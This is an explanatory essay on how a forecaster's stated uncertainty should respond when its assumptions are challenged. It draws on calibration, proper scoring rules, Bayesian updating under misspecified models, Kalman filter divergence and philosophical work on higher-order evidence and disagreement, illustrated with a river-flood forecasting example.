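# How a forecaster's uncertainty should change when its assumptions are challenged

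## What makes a forecast's stated uncertainty right or wrong?

A forecast is a claim about something nobody has observed yet, such as tomorrow's rainfall or next year's inflation. Many forecasts are a single number. A probability forecast instead assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, so its users can plan for results other than the most likely one. Weather services issue probability forecasts every day, and some central banks publish them for inflation.

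A forecast's probabilities depend on modelling assumptions, which the forecaster takes as true without giving them a probability. For example, a forecaster might assume that a trend is stable or that errors are independent of one another. The stated uncertainty is usually right only if these assumptions hold. Eventually, something challenges one of them: an outcome comes as a surprise, a critic finds a flaw, a rival model fits the data just as well, conditions change, or someone else simply disagrees. The forecaster then has to decide whether the forecast should become less certain, and by how much. Judging that decision requires a standard for when stated uncertainty is right.

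### Intervals, coverage and calibration

Suppose a hydrologist forecasts that a river will peak at 4.0 m after a storm, assuming that a reservoir upstream will release no water. She describes the likely error by a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their mean. Both measure spread, but the standard deviation is more convenient because it is in metres. If the possible peaks follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the mean and standard deviation together determine the probability that the peak will fall within any given range of heights.

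From these two numbers she can calculate a prediction interval, a range stated to contain the outcome with a given probability. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) describes the usual method, which is to add a multiple of the standard deviation of the forecast error to the point forecast for the upper limit and subtract it for the lower limit. For a 95% interval the multiple is 1.96, which gives 4.0 m plus or minus 0.59 m, or 3.41 m to 4.59 m.

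Suppose the river then peaks at 4.7 m. This is outside the interval, but that alone does not make the interval wrong, since one outcome in twenty should fall outside a 95% interval. The chance of at least one miss also rises quickly with the number of forecasts. Chatfield gives the example of a firm that forecasts its sales for each month of the coming year, with a separate 95% interval for each. The chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is far above 5%, and would be 46% if the months were independent.

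Testing a forecaster's stated uncertainty requires many forecasts. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall within the forecaster's intervals, and for 95% intervals it should be close to 95%. A forecaster whose 95% intervals contain only 80% of outcomes is overconfident. Calibration applies the same idea to stated probabilities in general. For example, about 80% of the events to which a forecaster gives an 80% probability should happen.

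Coverage at a single level is a coarse check because it doesn't measure where inside or outside the interval the outcomes fell. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe a finer check that uses the percentile at which each outcome fell within its own forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100. They tend to cluster at both ends when the forecasts are too narrow and in the middle when the forecasts are too wide.

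### Why calibration is not enough

Gneiting and colleagues use a simulation to show how little calibration can guarantee. On each of 10,000 simulated days, a computer draws a number μ, representing the state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the day's outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ each day and forecasts exactly that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and every day forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2.

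The climatological forecaster passes the test. Her 90% intervals contain 90.7% of the outcomes, compared with 90.0% for the ideal forecaster, and her percentiles are also spread evenly. But her intervals are 4.65 units wide, compared with 3.29 for the ideal forecaster, and she gives the same interval before a storm as before a calm day, so she can't help anyone decide whether to act today or tomorrow. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the real-world example of forecasting Seattle's maximum temperature on Independence Day from the record of past 4 July maxima. It notes that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness.

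Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, regardless of the outcome. It has no value alone, since anyone can be sharp by claiming certainty. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means choosing the most concentrated forecast among those that agree with the record.

The rule is a good guide, but passing a calibration check does not prove that the spread is right. The same paper includes sequences of forecasts that satisfy the percentile condition exactly even though their average variance is smaller than that of the true distributions. Errors can also cancel across forecasts. One forecaster in the simulation, modelled on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are centred half a unit too high, another's are centred half a unit too low, and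 the third student overstates the variance by 69%. Every forecast is wrong, yet the 90% intervals cover 89.5% of outcomes. Finding the fault would require checking each student's forecasts separately.

Even the climatological forecaster depends on an assumption, because the long-run distribution is a calibrated forecast only while the climate that produced it persists.

### Scores that reward honesty

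A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number, computed from the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best possible expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one.

The best-known example comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was concerned that forecasters were choosing their forecasts to suit the scoring system, and he looked for a score that would give them no reason to. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is q but states p. Her expected score is

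q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) reflects how uncertain she thinks the event is, and nothing she states can change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when she states what she believes, and it grows as her stated probability moves away from her belief, whether she overstates her confidence or understates it.

Brier applied the score to ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.21. The actual forecasts, which distinguished wet occasions from dry ones, scored better, at about 0.10. (Brier's own figures are 0.42 and 0.19, because his original formula counts the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, which gives twice the modern value.) Brier concluded that good agreement between forecast and observed probabilities is not sufficient to show that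 forecasts are useful.

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, or of the probability density if the outcome is continuous. Lower scores are again better. The score is also strictly proper, and it shows the difference between the simulated forecasters that coverage did not. The ideal forecaster averages 1.41, Hamill's forecaster 1.52, and the climatological forecaster 1.75.

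The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how they penalise a forecaster when an event she considered nearly impossible happens. If she gave the event a probability of 1%, her Brier score is 0.98, and if she gave it 0.01%, her score is hardly any worse, at 0.9998. The logarithmic score rises from 4.6 to 9.2 between the same two forecasts and has no upper limit, so a forecast of zero would receive an infinite penalty. Which score is preferable depends on how important it is for the decision at hand to distinguish a rare event from a nearly impossible one, and for a flood wall this matters a good deal.

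Some plausible scores are not proper. For example, a score could give a forecaster points equal to the probability she gave to what happened. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, she expects 0.58 points for saying 70% and 0.70 points for saying 100%, so the score rewards her for overstating her certainty. Gneiting and Raftery show the same fault for continuous quantities. They also examine a criterion that some statisticians use to choose between models, which adds the squared error of the forecast to the variance the forecaster stated. Lower totals are better, so she does best by stating a variance of zero.

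A proper score removes the forecaster's incentive to misreport a belief, but it does not help them form beliefs about possibilities they never considered. It can penalise such an omission only after an outcome has exposed it.

### Chance, ignorance and the choice of model

The climatological forecaster's variance of 2 has two equal parts. One unit is the scatter of outcomes around μ, which the ideal forecaster also faces. The other arises only because the climatological forecaster does not use μ. Statisticians often call the first part aleatory uncertainty (chance) and the second epistemic uncertainty (ignorance). Information can reduce only the second. The boundary between them depends on what anyone could know when the forecast is due, and in the simulation μ stands for everything a forecaster could have observed by then.

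A forecaster may be uncertain about a model's parameters or about the model itself. Suppose the hydrologist's model assumes that the river's peak rises by a fixed number of centimetres for each millimetre of rain. That number is a parameter she has to estimate from past floods, and with few floods the estimate is rough. Chatfield reports that the effect of parameter uncertainty on coverage is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations, and that it may matter when there are fewer than about 50, especially for models with many parameters and for forecasts far ahead.

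Uncertainty about the model is doubt about whether the peak rises in proportion to rainfall, or whether the model omits something that matters. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) separates doubt about whether the model was right for the historical data from doubt about whether, even if it was, it will stay right. A long record of successful forecasts mainly helps with the first doubt. A dam, a new channel or a change in how people use the land can make a model wrong even if it described every earlier flood correctly.

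The standard formulae for prediction intervals leave out uncertainty about the model and its parameters. They give the variance of the forecast error assuming that the model is true and its parameters are known, and in practice analysts put their estimates into the formulae as though they were the true values. Chatfield finds this illogical. An analyst who searches a wide class of models for the best fit has admitted that she does not know the true model, but she then computes her intervals as if she did.

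Within-model uncertainty is the spread a forecast has if its assumptions are true. Between-model uncertainty is the extra spread that comes from not knowing which set of assumptions is true, and it can be the larger of the two. Chatfield describes an example, published by the statistician David Draper in 1995, in which ten econometric models used data up to 1980 to forecast oil prices for 1990. The forecasts were often very different, and none of the models' intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the overall predictive variance to uncertainty within the selected model. The total variance was therefore about five times as large as that model's own variance, and the standard deviation about 2.2 times as large, so an interval computed from that model alone would have been less than half as wide as the full uncertainty required. Oil prices after 1980 were unusually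 hard to forecast, so 20% is not a reliable guide to the typical share. But an analyst using only one of the ten models could not have detected the problem from that model's formula.

The river forecast has the same gap. The town's flood wall is 5.0 m high, 1.0 m (3.3 standard deviations) above the forecast peak. A normal distribution puts about 0.04% of its probability beyond that point, so the river appears to have roughly a 1 in 2,300 chance of overtopping the wall.

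The hydrologist calculated the 0.04% chance of overtopping by assuming that the upstream reservoir releases no water. Her standard deviation of 0.3 m may accurately reflect the other sources of uncertainty, such as the rainfall and how strongly the river responds to it. She may also have a long record of calibrated and sharp forecasts, but all of them were for storms during which the gates stayed shut. Neither is evidence of how accurate her forecast would be if the operators opened the gates, and the 0.04% doesn't account for the chance that they will.

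## Why can a wrong model become more certain?

Suppose the hydrologist's assumption fails because the operators open the reservoir gates, and the river gauge starts to read far above anything she forecast. Whether her forecast becomes less certain depends on how her model turns data into probabilities. In some of the most widely used models, the stated uncertainty shrinks whatever the readings are.

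Many of these models rely on Bayesian updating. A forecaster starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible value of an unknown quantity. When data arrive, she multiplies each value's probability by how probable the data would be if that value were true. She then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior distribution.

### A surprise that narrows the forecast

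A forecaster is estimating a quantity, and her prior for it is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. She measures it once, with an instrument whose error is normal with the same mean and variance, and she treats both variances as known. Before measuring, she expects a reading near 0, with a variance of 2 (the quantity's variance plus the error's), or a standard deviation of 1.41. The reading is 10, about seven standard deviations from what she expected. Under her model, the probability of a reading at least that far from 0, in either direction, was about 1.5 in a trillion.

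For a prior mean m, prior variance v, error variance s and reading y, the update is

posterior mean = (s·m + v·y) / (v + s)

posterior variance = v·s / (v + s).

Her posterior therefore has a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.5. The variance has halved, even though the observation should have made her doubt the whole set-up. The reading y affects the mean but not the variance, so a reading of 0 would have left her just as certain.

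Her prior put 95% of its probability between about −2 and 2, and the reading on its own points to a value between about 8 and 12. Her new 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 6.4, which overlaps neither range. Most people shown these numbers would suspect that either the prior or the instrument was wrong. The model cannot represent that suspicion because both variances are fixed, so it can only average the prior and the reading.

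A wrong model can become more certain because of the shape of the normal curve. The logarithm of a normal density is a parabola, which has the same curvature everywhere. Bayesian updating adds the logarithms of the prior and of the probability of the data. When both are parabolas, their sum is always more sharply curved than either, however far apart their peaks are, so the updated distribution is narrower.

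Larger models can behave in the same way. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (Fisher and Marzouk, 2025) studies neural networks, which pass their inputs through successive layers of adjustable weights. If the inner weights are fixed and only the last layer learns from data, the observed outcomes affect a prediction's mean but not its variance, which depends on the inputs and the assumed noise. If the inner weights are also uncertain, outcomes can affect the variance too, because the data determine how probable each setting of those weights is, and different settings may give different predictions.

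### What a wrong model becomes certain of

The example above involved a single improbable reading, but a longer record does not necessarily help. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters describes how the data arise. The uncertainty about such a model's parameters can still become extremely small as data accumulate.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, independently, but a forecaster considers only two possible rates, 60% and 30%, and thinks them equally likely. After 100 days, 50 of them wet, her odds are about 790 to 1 in favour of 60%. After 200 days, 100 of them wet, they are about 630,000 to 1. Yet the record now fits the 60% rate less well than before, since that rate implies 120 wet days in 200, and 100 is almost three standard deviations below that. Her confidence keeps growing because updating compares the two rates only with each other. The 60% rate fits the record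 badly but still better than the 30% rate does, so each further day multiplies the odds in its favour by about the same factor on average.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, a large enough sample confines the posterior to a limited set of parameter values. This set depends on the model, the prior and the actual distribution of the data. It contains only the true value if the model is correct, but may contain several values if the model is wrong, in which case the posterior need not converge to a fixed distribution over them.

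If the two candidate rates are changed to 60% and 40%, both are equally far from the true rate of 50%. The odds are then 58 to 1 for the higher rate if 55 of the first 100 days are wet, and 58 to 1 for the lower rate if 45 are. Both counts are ordinary, only one standard deviation from the expected 50. Two forecasters who use the same model in similar towns could therefore easily become confident of opposite conclusions.

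*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that, as data accumulate, the posterior of a sufficiently smooth model approaches a narrow normal distribution around the parameter value closest to the truth, provided there is only one such value. The closest value is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This divergence measures how much worse a forecast's expected logarithmic score is than that of the true distribution. A misspecified posterior therefore concentrates on the best-scoring value in the model, even if that value scores poorly.

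The width of the posterior can be wrong even when its centre is right. In an example from the same paper, the model assumes that observations have a variance of 1 and estimates their mean. The estimate approaches the true mean whatever the true variance is, but the width of the interval depends only on the assumed variance and the number of observations. If the true standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, a 95% interval contains the true mean only about 49% of the time. If it is 0.5, the interval almost always contains the true mean.

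Collecting more data narrows the interval in both cases but leaves its coverage unchanged. Jewson (*Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, 2026) points out that this makes a wrong model more troublesome than a poor prior, whose influence fades as the sample grows. A long record therefore does little to protect against a false assumption, and it can make matters worse if people take the narrow interval as evidence that the model is right.

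### An estimate that stops moving

The problem matters in practice when conditions change partway through a record. Suppose a gauge measures a river's level once a minute, with independent errors of standard deviation 1 cm. A hydrologist's model assumes the level is constant, and she starts with no useful prior, so her estimate is the average of all the readings. After 100 readings, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.1 cm.

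Then the operators open a gate and the river rises by 10 cm at once. After another 100 readings, all scattered around the new level, her estimate has risen by only 5 cm, because half of the readings in the average were taken before the rise. The estimate's stated standard deviation has fallen to 0.07 cm, so the true level is about 70 standard deviations away from it.

The estimate eventually approaches the new level and is within 1 cm of it 900 readings after the jump. But her 95% interval keeps narrowing too, so it does not contain the true level again until she has about 260,000 readings, or six months of measurements.

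Engineers know the same failure from the Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks a changing quantity, such as a spacecraft's position, from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the next measurement, then moves its estimate by a fraction, called the gain, of the gap between the prediction and the measurement. The hydrologist's average is a simple Kalman filter whose gain falls from 1% at the first reading after the jump to 0.5% a hundred readings later. The standard filter computes the gain and the stated variance from the variances the engineer assumed at the start, so the size of the gaps affects neither.

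If the assumed variances are too small, the gain falls too far and new measurements barely move the estimate, even when they contradict it. The estimate can then drift away from the truth while the stated error stays small, which engineers call divergence. This happened in early uses of the filter to calculate orbits, and *Adaptive filtering* (Jazwinski, 1969) presented a method to prevent it. Engineers often fix the problem by adding variance at each step to account for changes the model leaves out. This keeps the gain from falling to zero, but they still have to choose how much variance to add.

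Just after the gate opened, the gaps between the hydrologist's predictions and the readings averaged about 10 cm, while her model implied a standard deviation of about 1 cm. These gaps were ample warning that the model was wrong, but her formula for the variance didn't use them.

### Models that can widen after a surprise

The outcome can affect a Bayesian model's stated spread if the model treats something about the spread as unknown, so none of this is a defect of Bayesian updating itself.

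The simplest change is to treat the variance as unknown. Go back to the reading of 10, and suppose that the forecaster expects the error variance to be 1 but allows that it could be several times larger. (To keep the algebra exact, the variance has an inverse-gamma distribution with shape 3 and scale 2, and the prior variance of the quantity itself is equal to the error variance.) Her prior variance for the quantity is still 1 on average, and the posterior mean is still 5, but the posterior variance is now

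(2 + y²/4) / 5.

Her posterior variance is 5.4 after a reading of 10, over ten times the value from the model with known variances, and 0.4 after a reading of 0. Any reading more than about 3.5 from zero leaves her less certain than before, because a large gap is evidence that the underlying variance is larger than she thought.

Another change is to use distributions with heavy tails, which give more probability to extreme values. Jewson describes this as the traditional Bayesian response to outliers, usually with Student's t distribution in place of the normal. The Cauchy distribution is a very heavy-tailed member of that family, and using it in the same example gives strikingly different answers depending on where it goes:

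| Prior | Measurement error | Result after a reading of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Mean 5, variance 0.5 |
| Normal | Cauchy | Mean 0.2, variance 1.02 |
| Cauchy | Normal | Mean 9.8, variance 1.02 |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | Two peaks, near 0 and near 10 |

If only the errors have heavy tails, the forecaster treats the reading as a fluke and mostly keeps her prior. If only the prior has heavy tails, she follows the reading. If both do, she can't tell which to discard, and the middle half of her distribution widens from between −1 and 1 before the reading to between 0.35 and 9.65 after it. Only in this third case does her posterior show the obvious conflict between the prior and the reading.

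When two sources of information disagree, the tails determine which one the forecaster gives up, so heavy tails do not automatically widen the forecast. She has to choose the tails with little evidence because extreme observations are rare. Jewson notes that small changes to the tails can lead to very different conclusions. He also cites a 2023 analysis by Gagnon and Hayashi, who found regression problems in which even the tails of Student's t were too light to remove the influence of outliers.

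A forecaster can instead estimate the tails from the data and revise them as new data arrive. *Understanding Uncertainty Shocks and the Role of Black Swans* (Orlik and Veldkamp, 2022), a Federal Reserve staff working paper, does this for US economic growth. Its simulated forecaster re-estimates a model each quarter, using only the figures available at the time. The model allows growth to be skewed, so deep slumps can be more likely than equally large booms. It keeps the underlying variance of shocks constant, so her uncertainty changes only with what she learns and the current state of the economy.

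The forecaster's uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation of its forecast for the next quarter's annualised growth, averaged 3.15 percentage points. This uncertainty varied over time, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. When Orlik and Veldkamp gave the forecaster fixed parameters, that variation fell to 0.02 points. A model with a normal distribution and re-estimated parameters produced about half as much variation as the skewed model.

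Most of the variation came from the estimated chance of a "black swan", defined as growth of −10% or worse. A normal distribution fitted to the historical record would give this a fixed probability of 0.28% a quarter, or about once in a century. The skewed model's estimate rose from 0.04% in early 2007 to over 18% in the third quarter of 2009. A small change in the estimated skewness barely affects the probability of ordinary growth, but it can multiply the probability of an extreme outcome.

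Good news was also a trigger. Between 1971 and 1973, a run of fairly good quarters raised the estimated mean, which made the old slumps look more extreme by comparison. The model's estimate of skewness therefore increased, and the estimated density at growth of −13.4% doubled.

The 18% figure is doubtful as a forecast, since at that rate such a collapse would occur about every year and a half. But Orlik and Veldkamp aim to describe how forecasters form beliefs. As evidence, they find that their model reproduces a long-standing bias in professional forecasts of US growth, which from 1968 to early 2022 were about 0.3 percentage points too low on average. Their results show that re-estimating the tails can make a forecast much wider, but not that the added width is the right amount.

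### Why evidence should narrow a forecast on average

If a surprise can rightly make a forecaster less certain, it might seem that she should expect new evidence to be as likely to widen her forecast as to narrow it. But for a fixed unknown quantity X, evidence D can't increase the variance on average. The law of total variance states that

Var(X) = E[Var(X | D)] + Var(E[X | D]),

where E denotes an expected value. The left-hand side is her variance now. On the right are the variance she expects to have after seeing the evidence and the variance of her future estimate as she sees it today. The last term can't be negative, so the variance she expects to have can't exceed the variance she has now.

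For a yes-or-no event the proof takes one line. Let p be her current probability and q the probability she will hold after seeing the evidence. She doesn't know q yet, but its expected value must be p, because p already averages over everything she might learn. The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p is p(1 − p), so the variance she expects to have is

E[q(1 − q)] = p − E[q²] = p(1 − p) − Var(q).

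Suppose the hydrologist is 95% sure that the flood wall will hold, which gives a variance of 0.0475. She thinks there is a 10% chance that an inspection will find a crack, which would cut her probability to 60% and raise the variance to 0.24, five times its present value. Her possible future probabilities, weighted by their chances, have to average 95%, so a clean inspection must raise her probability to 98.9% and lower the variance to 0.011. With the same weights, the expected variance after the inspection is 0.034, about 29% lower than now.

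The same law holds for the model with unknown variance. A reading of 10 raised its variance from 1 to 5.4, but the posterior variance averages 0.5 over all the readings possible under the model. A reading large enough to raise the variance has only about a 2% chance under the model, so the reductions after ordinary readings far outweigh the rare increases.

Suppose the hydrologist says she is 95% sure. She sees a 10% chance that an inspection will find a crack, which would lower her probability to 60%, and a clean inspection would leave it at 95%. Her expected probability after the inspection is then 91.5%, so she should give that figure today. In general, a forecaster who expects criticism to lower her confidence should already be less sure, unless her confidence would rise enough to compensate if the criticism never came or proved weak. Similarly, if she expects her variance for a fixed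 quantity to be larger next month, her current variance is too small.

The law describes what a forecaster expects under her own probabilities, so it does not cover possibilities she left out. The hydrologist gave no probability to open gates, so the forecast could not allow for learning that they were open. The law also applies only while the quantity being forecast stays the same. Orlik and Veldkamp's forecaster predicts a different quarter each time, so her uncertainty can rise from one forecast to the next without violating the law.

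### Testing how much beliefs move

The same reasoning gives a check on forecasters that requires no knowledge of the evidence they saw. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, a working paper whose final version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021, compare two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in p(1 − p) from the first forecast to the last. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the two are equal on average. In a single step from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction works out as

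(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q),

and the expected value of this is zero because q averages p. The flood-wall example satisfies the rule, with 0.0136 on both sides.

A forecaster's beliefs move too much if she keeps changing her mind without becoming surer, as people do when they overreact to news or forget what they knew before. Her beliefs move too little if she becomes sure without changing them enough, which can happen when she underreacts to news or reads new evidence as support for what she already thinks.

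Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%. Random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to explain this excess, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a belief near 50%. The excess also persisted within individuals from one half of the year to the next, which suggests a stable habit. The volunteers' pay did not depend on accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much, while a baseball website's algorithmic estimates of each team's chance of winning moved about 7% too little.

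In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) used an experiment and data from betting and financial markets to show that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones. A forecaster could therefore move her estimates too much overall, by overreacting to minor news, and still revise them too little when someone shows that a central assumption is false.

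A forecaster who updates correctly on a wrong model can pass the test, because her beliefs may be exactly those of a forecaster with a correct model of a different process. Adding the final outcome to the record exposes many of these cases.

Sometimes the movement of an estimate is enough to cast doubt on the model behind it. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a model is right, the squared changes in its numerical estimate should on average add up to the fall in the estimate's stated variance. In the 100 readings after the gate opened, the stated variance of the hydrologist's estimate fell by 0.005 cm², but its squared changes added up to about 0.3 cm², roughly sixty times as much. If her model had been right, the chance of so much movement would have been at most one in sixty.

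## Which challenges are reasons to be less certain?

After the gate opened, the gauge readings left little doubt that the hydrologist's model was wrong. Most challenges are harder to judge. How much a challenge should change a forecast ranges from not at all to a great deal.

### How much likelier is the challenge if the assumption fails?

A challenge is evidence against an assumption only if it is more likely to occur when the assumption fails than when it holds. The forecaster multiplies the odds that the assumption fails by the ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, to get the new odds. This is Bayesian updating again, but applied to the assumption itself instead of to a quantity inside the model.

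Suppose a hydrologist's river forecast assumes that a reservoir will release no water. According to the operators' logs, they opened the gates in 4% of similar storms, so the odds of a release are 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. A second hydrologist then objects to the assumption. In the many similar forecasts he has reviewed, he objected in 60% of the cases where the assumption failed and 10% of the cases where it held. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds of a release rise to 6 to 24, which is a probability of 20%.

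Counting storms gives the same answer. Of 1,000 similar storms, 40 would involve a release, and he would object in 24 of those and in 96 of the other 960. That makes 120 objections, of which 24, or 20%, are correct. Although most of his objections are wrong, an objection makes a release five times as likely as before. A higher chance of a release widens the forecast and raises its centre, by an amount that depends on how much water a release would add.

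His silence is also evidence. He would raise no objection in 880 of the 1,000 storms, and only 16 of those would involve a release, so the chance of a release falls to 1.8% when he stays silent.

A reviewer who asks "Are you sure?" about every forecast is just as likely to ask when the assumption holds as when it fails, so the ratio is 1 and the chance that the assumption fails stays at 4%. If she were slightly selective, and asked about 90% of the forecasts whose assumption failed and 60% of the rest, her question would raise the chance to 5.9%. Even an automatic question may prompt the hydrologist to check her work, but then the evidence is what she finds.

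The two percentages are hard to estimate. If the second hydrologist's 60% comes from only ten failures, a 95% confidence interval for his true rate runs from about 26% to 88%. The chance of a release could then be anywhere from 10% to 27%. She has good reason to raise her 4%, but the exact figure of 20% is much less certain.

### What different challenges do to a forecast

The likelihood ratio determines how much the chance of failure changes. What the challenge reveals then determines whether the forecast widens, narrows, or shifts without changing width.

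| Challenge | Usual effect on the forecast | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising outcome | Widen | Leave alone if misses are no more common than the intervals allow |
| Flaw in the reasoning | Shift if the correction is known, widen if it isn't | Narrow if the flaw had inflated the spread |
| Rival model that fits equally well | Widen | Leave alone if both models give the same forecast |
| Changed conditions | Shift if the effect is known, widen if it isn't | Narrow if the change rules something out |
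| Disagreement by someone equally informed | Widen, and shift towards their view | Narrow if they are usually wrong on such questions |
| Bare doubt | Leave alone | Widen slightly if the doubter is selective |

A challenge widens a forecast most when it leaves the forecaster unsure whether her assumption holds. Suppose that halfway through the storm the river is above the hydrologist's 95% interval for that hour. This happens 2.5% of the time if the gates are shut and, she judges, half the time if they are open. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the probability of a release rises from 4% to about 45%. Her forecast should now be very wide, because two quite different peaks are almost equally likely. If the operators then confirm that the gates are open, the forecast should narrow again around the higher peak.

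The effect of a changed condition also depends on what the forecaster learns about it. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) describes a scientist who learns that a power surge has put a laboratory instrument out of calibration, so its readings no longer support the hypothesis they seemed to support. If a surge damaged the river gauge in some unknown way, the hydrologist should widen her forecast. If a technician found that the gauge now reads 20 cm too high, she could subtract 20 cm and keep roughly the same spread. If engineers had locked the gates shut for repairs, she could rule out a release.

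A rival model can weaken a conclusion without casting doubt on any of the evidence. Christensen gives the example of a juror who has strong evidence, including appearance and habits, that a man committed a murder, and then learns that the man has an identical twin with the same habits. The evidence is as reliable as before, but it now fits both men. Similarly, two models of a river may fit every recorded flood and give the same forecast for an ordinary storm. If their forecasts for an extreme storm differ by a metre, only the extreme-storm forecast needs widening.

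How the rival came to fit the evidence also matters. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, points out that a hypothesis gains no extra credibility from explaining evidence it was built to explain. Anyone can fit twenty past floods with a model that has twenty adjustable parameters, whether or not the hydrologist's model is right. A model developed for other rivers that also fits this one is a more serious challenge.

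A flaw in the reasoning often has a definite correction. If the hydrologist typed in the wrong rainfall figure, she should rerun the model and report the new answer. Christensen mentions a forecaster who learns that she has been systematically too optimistic about the weather. She should lower her probability of sunshine, although she has learned nothing new about the weather itself.

### Evidence about the forecaster

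Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has reasoned. In one of Christensen's cases, a doctor diagnoses a patient and then learns from a nurse that he himself has been awake for 36 hours. He should be less confident in the diagnosis until he has rechecked it, because his lack of sleep makes a mistake more likely, even though it has no bearing on what is wrong with the patient. A rested colleague who reached the same diagnosis from the same symptoms would not have this reason for doubt.

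Christensen imagines a drug that makes 80% of people get logic puzzles wrong almost every time, though they feel normal. The other 20% are immune. A woman solves a puzzle and then hears that the drug was in her coffee. She might be immune, but she can't argue that she must be because her answer is obviously correct, since the affected people say that too. Going by the drug's record, her answer has only about a 20% chance of being right. Christensen argues that she has to set aside her original reasons, at least in part, even if they are conclusive.

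A forecaster with a record of her past forecasts can apply the same idea more precisely. Suppose the hydrologist finds that the 95% intervals she issued after night shifts contained only 75% of outcomes. If her errors were normally distributed around zero, their true standard deviation was about 1.7 times the one she stated. After another night shift, she should therefore replace 0.3 m with about 0.5 m, even if she can find no mistake in her work. *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* defends a version of this policy of matching confidence to reliability.

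Not everyone accepts that such evidence should change a forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot who correctly calculates that she almost certainly has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is at an altitude where lack of oxygen can impair reasoning without warning, and where pilots get such calculations right only half the time. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio objects that the gauges still strongly support the conclusion that there is enough fuel, so doubting it would violate the rule of believing what one's evidence supports. Adding an exception to that rule does not help, because the pilot could also have reason to doubt that she is applying the exception correctly.

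Some philosophers, including Lasonen-Aarnio, therefore hold that the pilot should stay confident about the fuel while believing that her evidence probably does not support that confidence. Sophie Horowitz replies that this view would allow absurd reasoning. After several such flights, the pilot could count all her answers as correct and conclude from this excellent record that the altitude had never affected her.

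Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield also point out that a perfectly rational thinker's doubts about her own reasoning are predictably misleading, because they can only move her away from what the evidence supports. Forecasters make mistakes, so this is a weak reason for them to ignore their records. The hydrologist will get better scores on average if she widens her intervals after night shifts, whichever account of what her evidence supports is right. The objections are stronger when nobody has a record of how often the forecaster errs in such conditions, because she then has little basis for deciding how much of her original reasoning to set aside.

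### When equally informed people disagree

Disagreement can also be evidence of a mistake. In another of Christensen's cases, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that they owe $43 each, and the other gets $45. They are equally good at this, and when they disagreed in the past, each was right half the time. Christensen holds that the first friend should now be about equally confident in the two answers.

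Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this as the equal-weight view. He imagines two equally good judges who watch the same horse race and become confident that different horses won. Suppose one of them thought, each time they disagreed, that she had a 70% chance of being right. After 100 disagreements, she would believe she had been right about 70 times and the other judge about 30. She would conclude that she was the better judge without checking any of the results, which Elga considers absurd.

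Under Elga's precise rule, the forecaster's probability of being right should be the one she would have given before thinking about the disputed question, taking into account the circumstances of the disagreement. This does not always lead to an even split. If one diner calculates a share of $28 for a modest meal and her friend says $280, she can favour her own answer, because she would have expected an answer that absurd to be wrong. The second hydrologist's objection to the river forecast is correct 20% of the time, so the rule gives it a probability of 20%. He may be as skilled as the first hydrologist, but releases are rare, and most of his warnings about them are false alarms.

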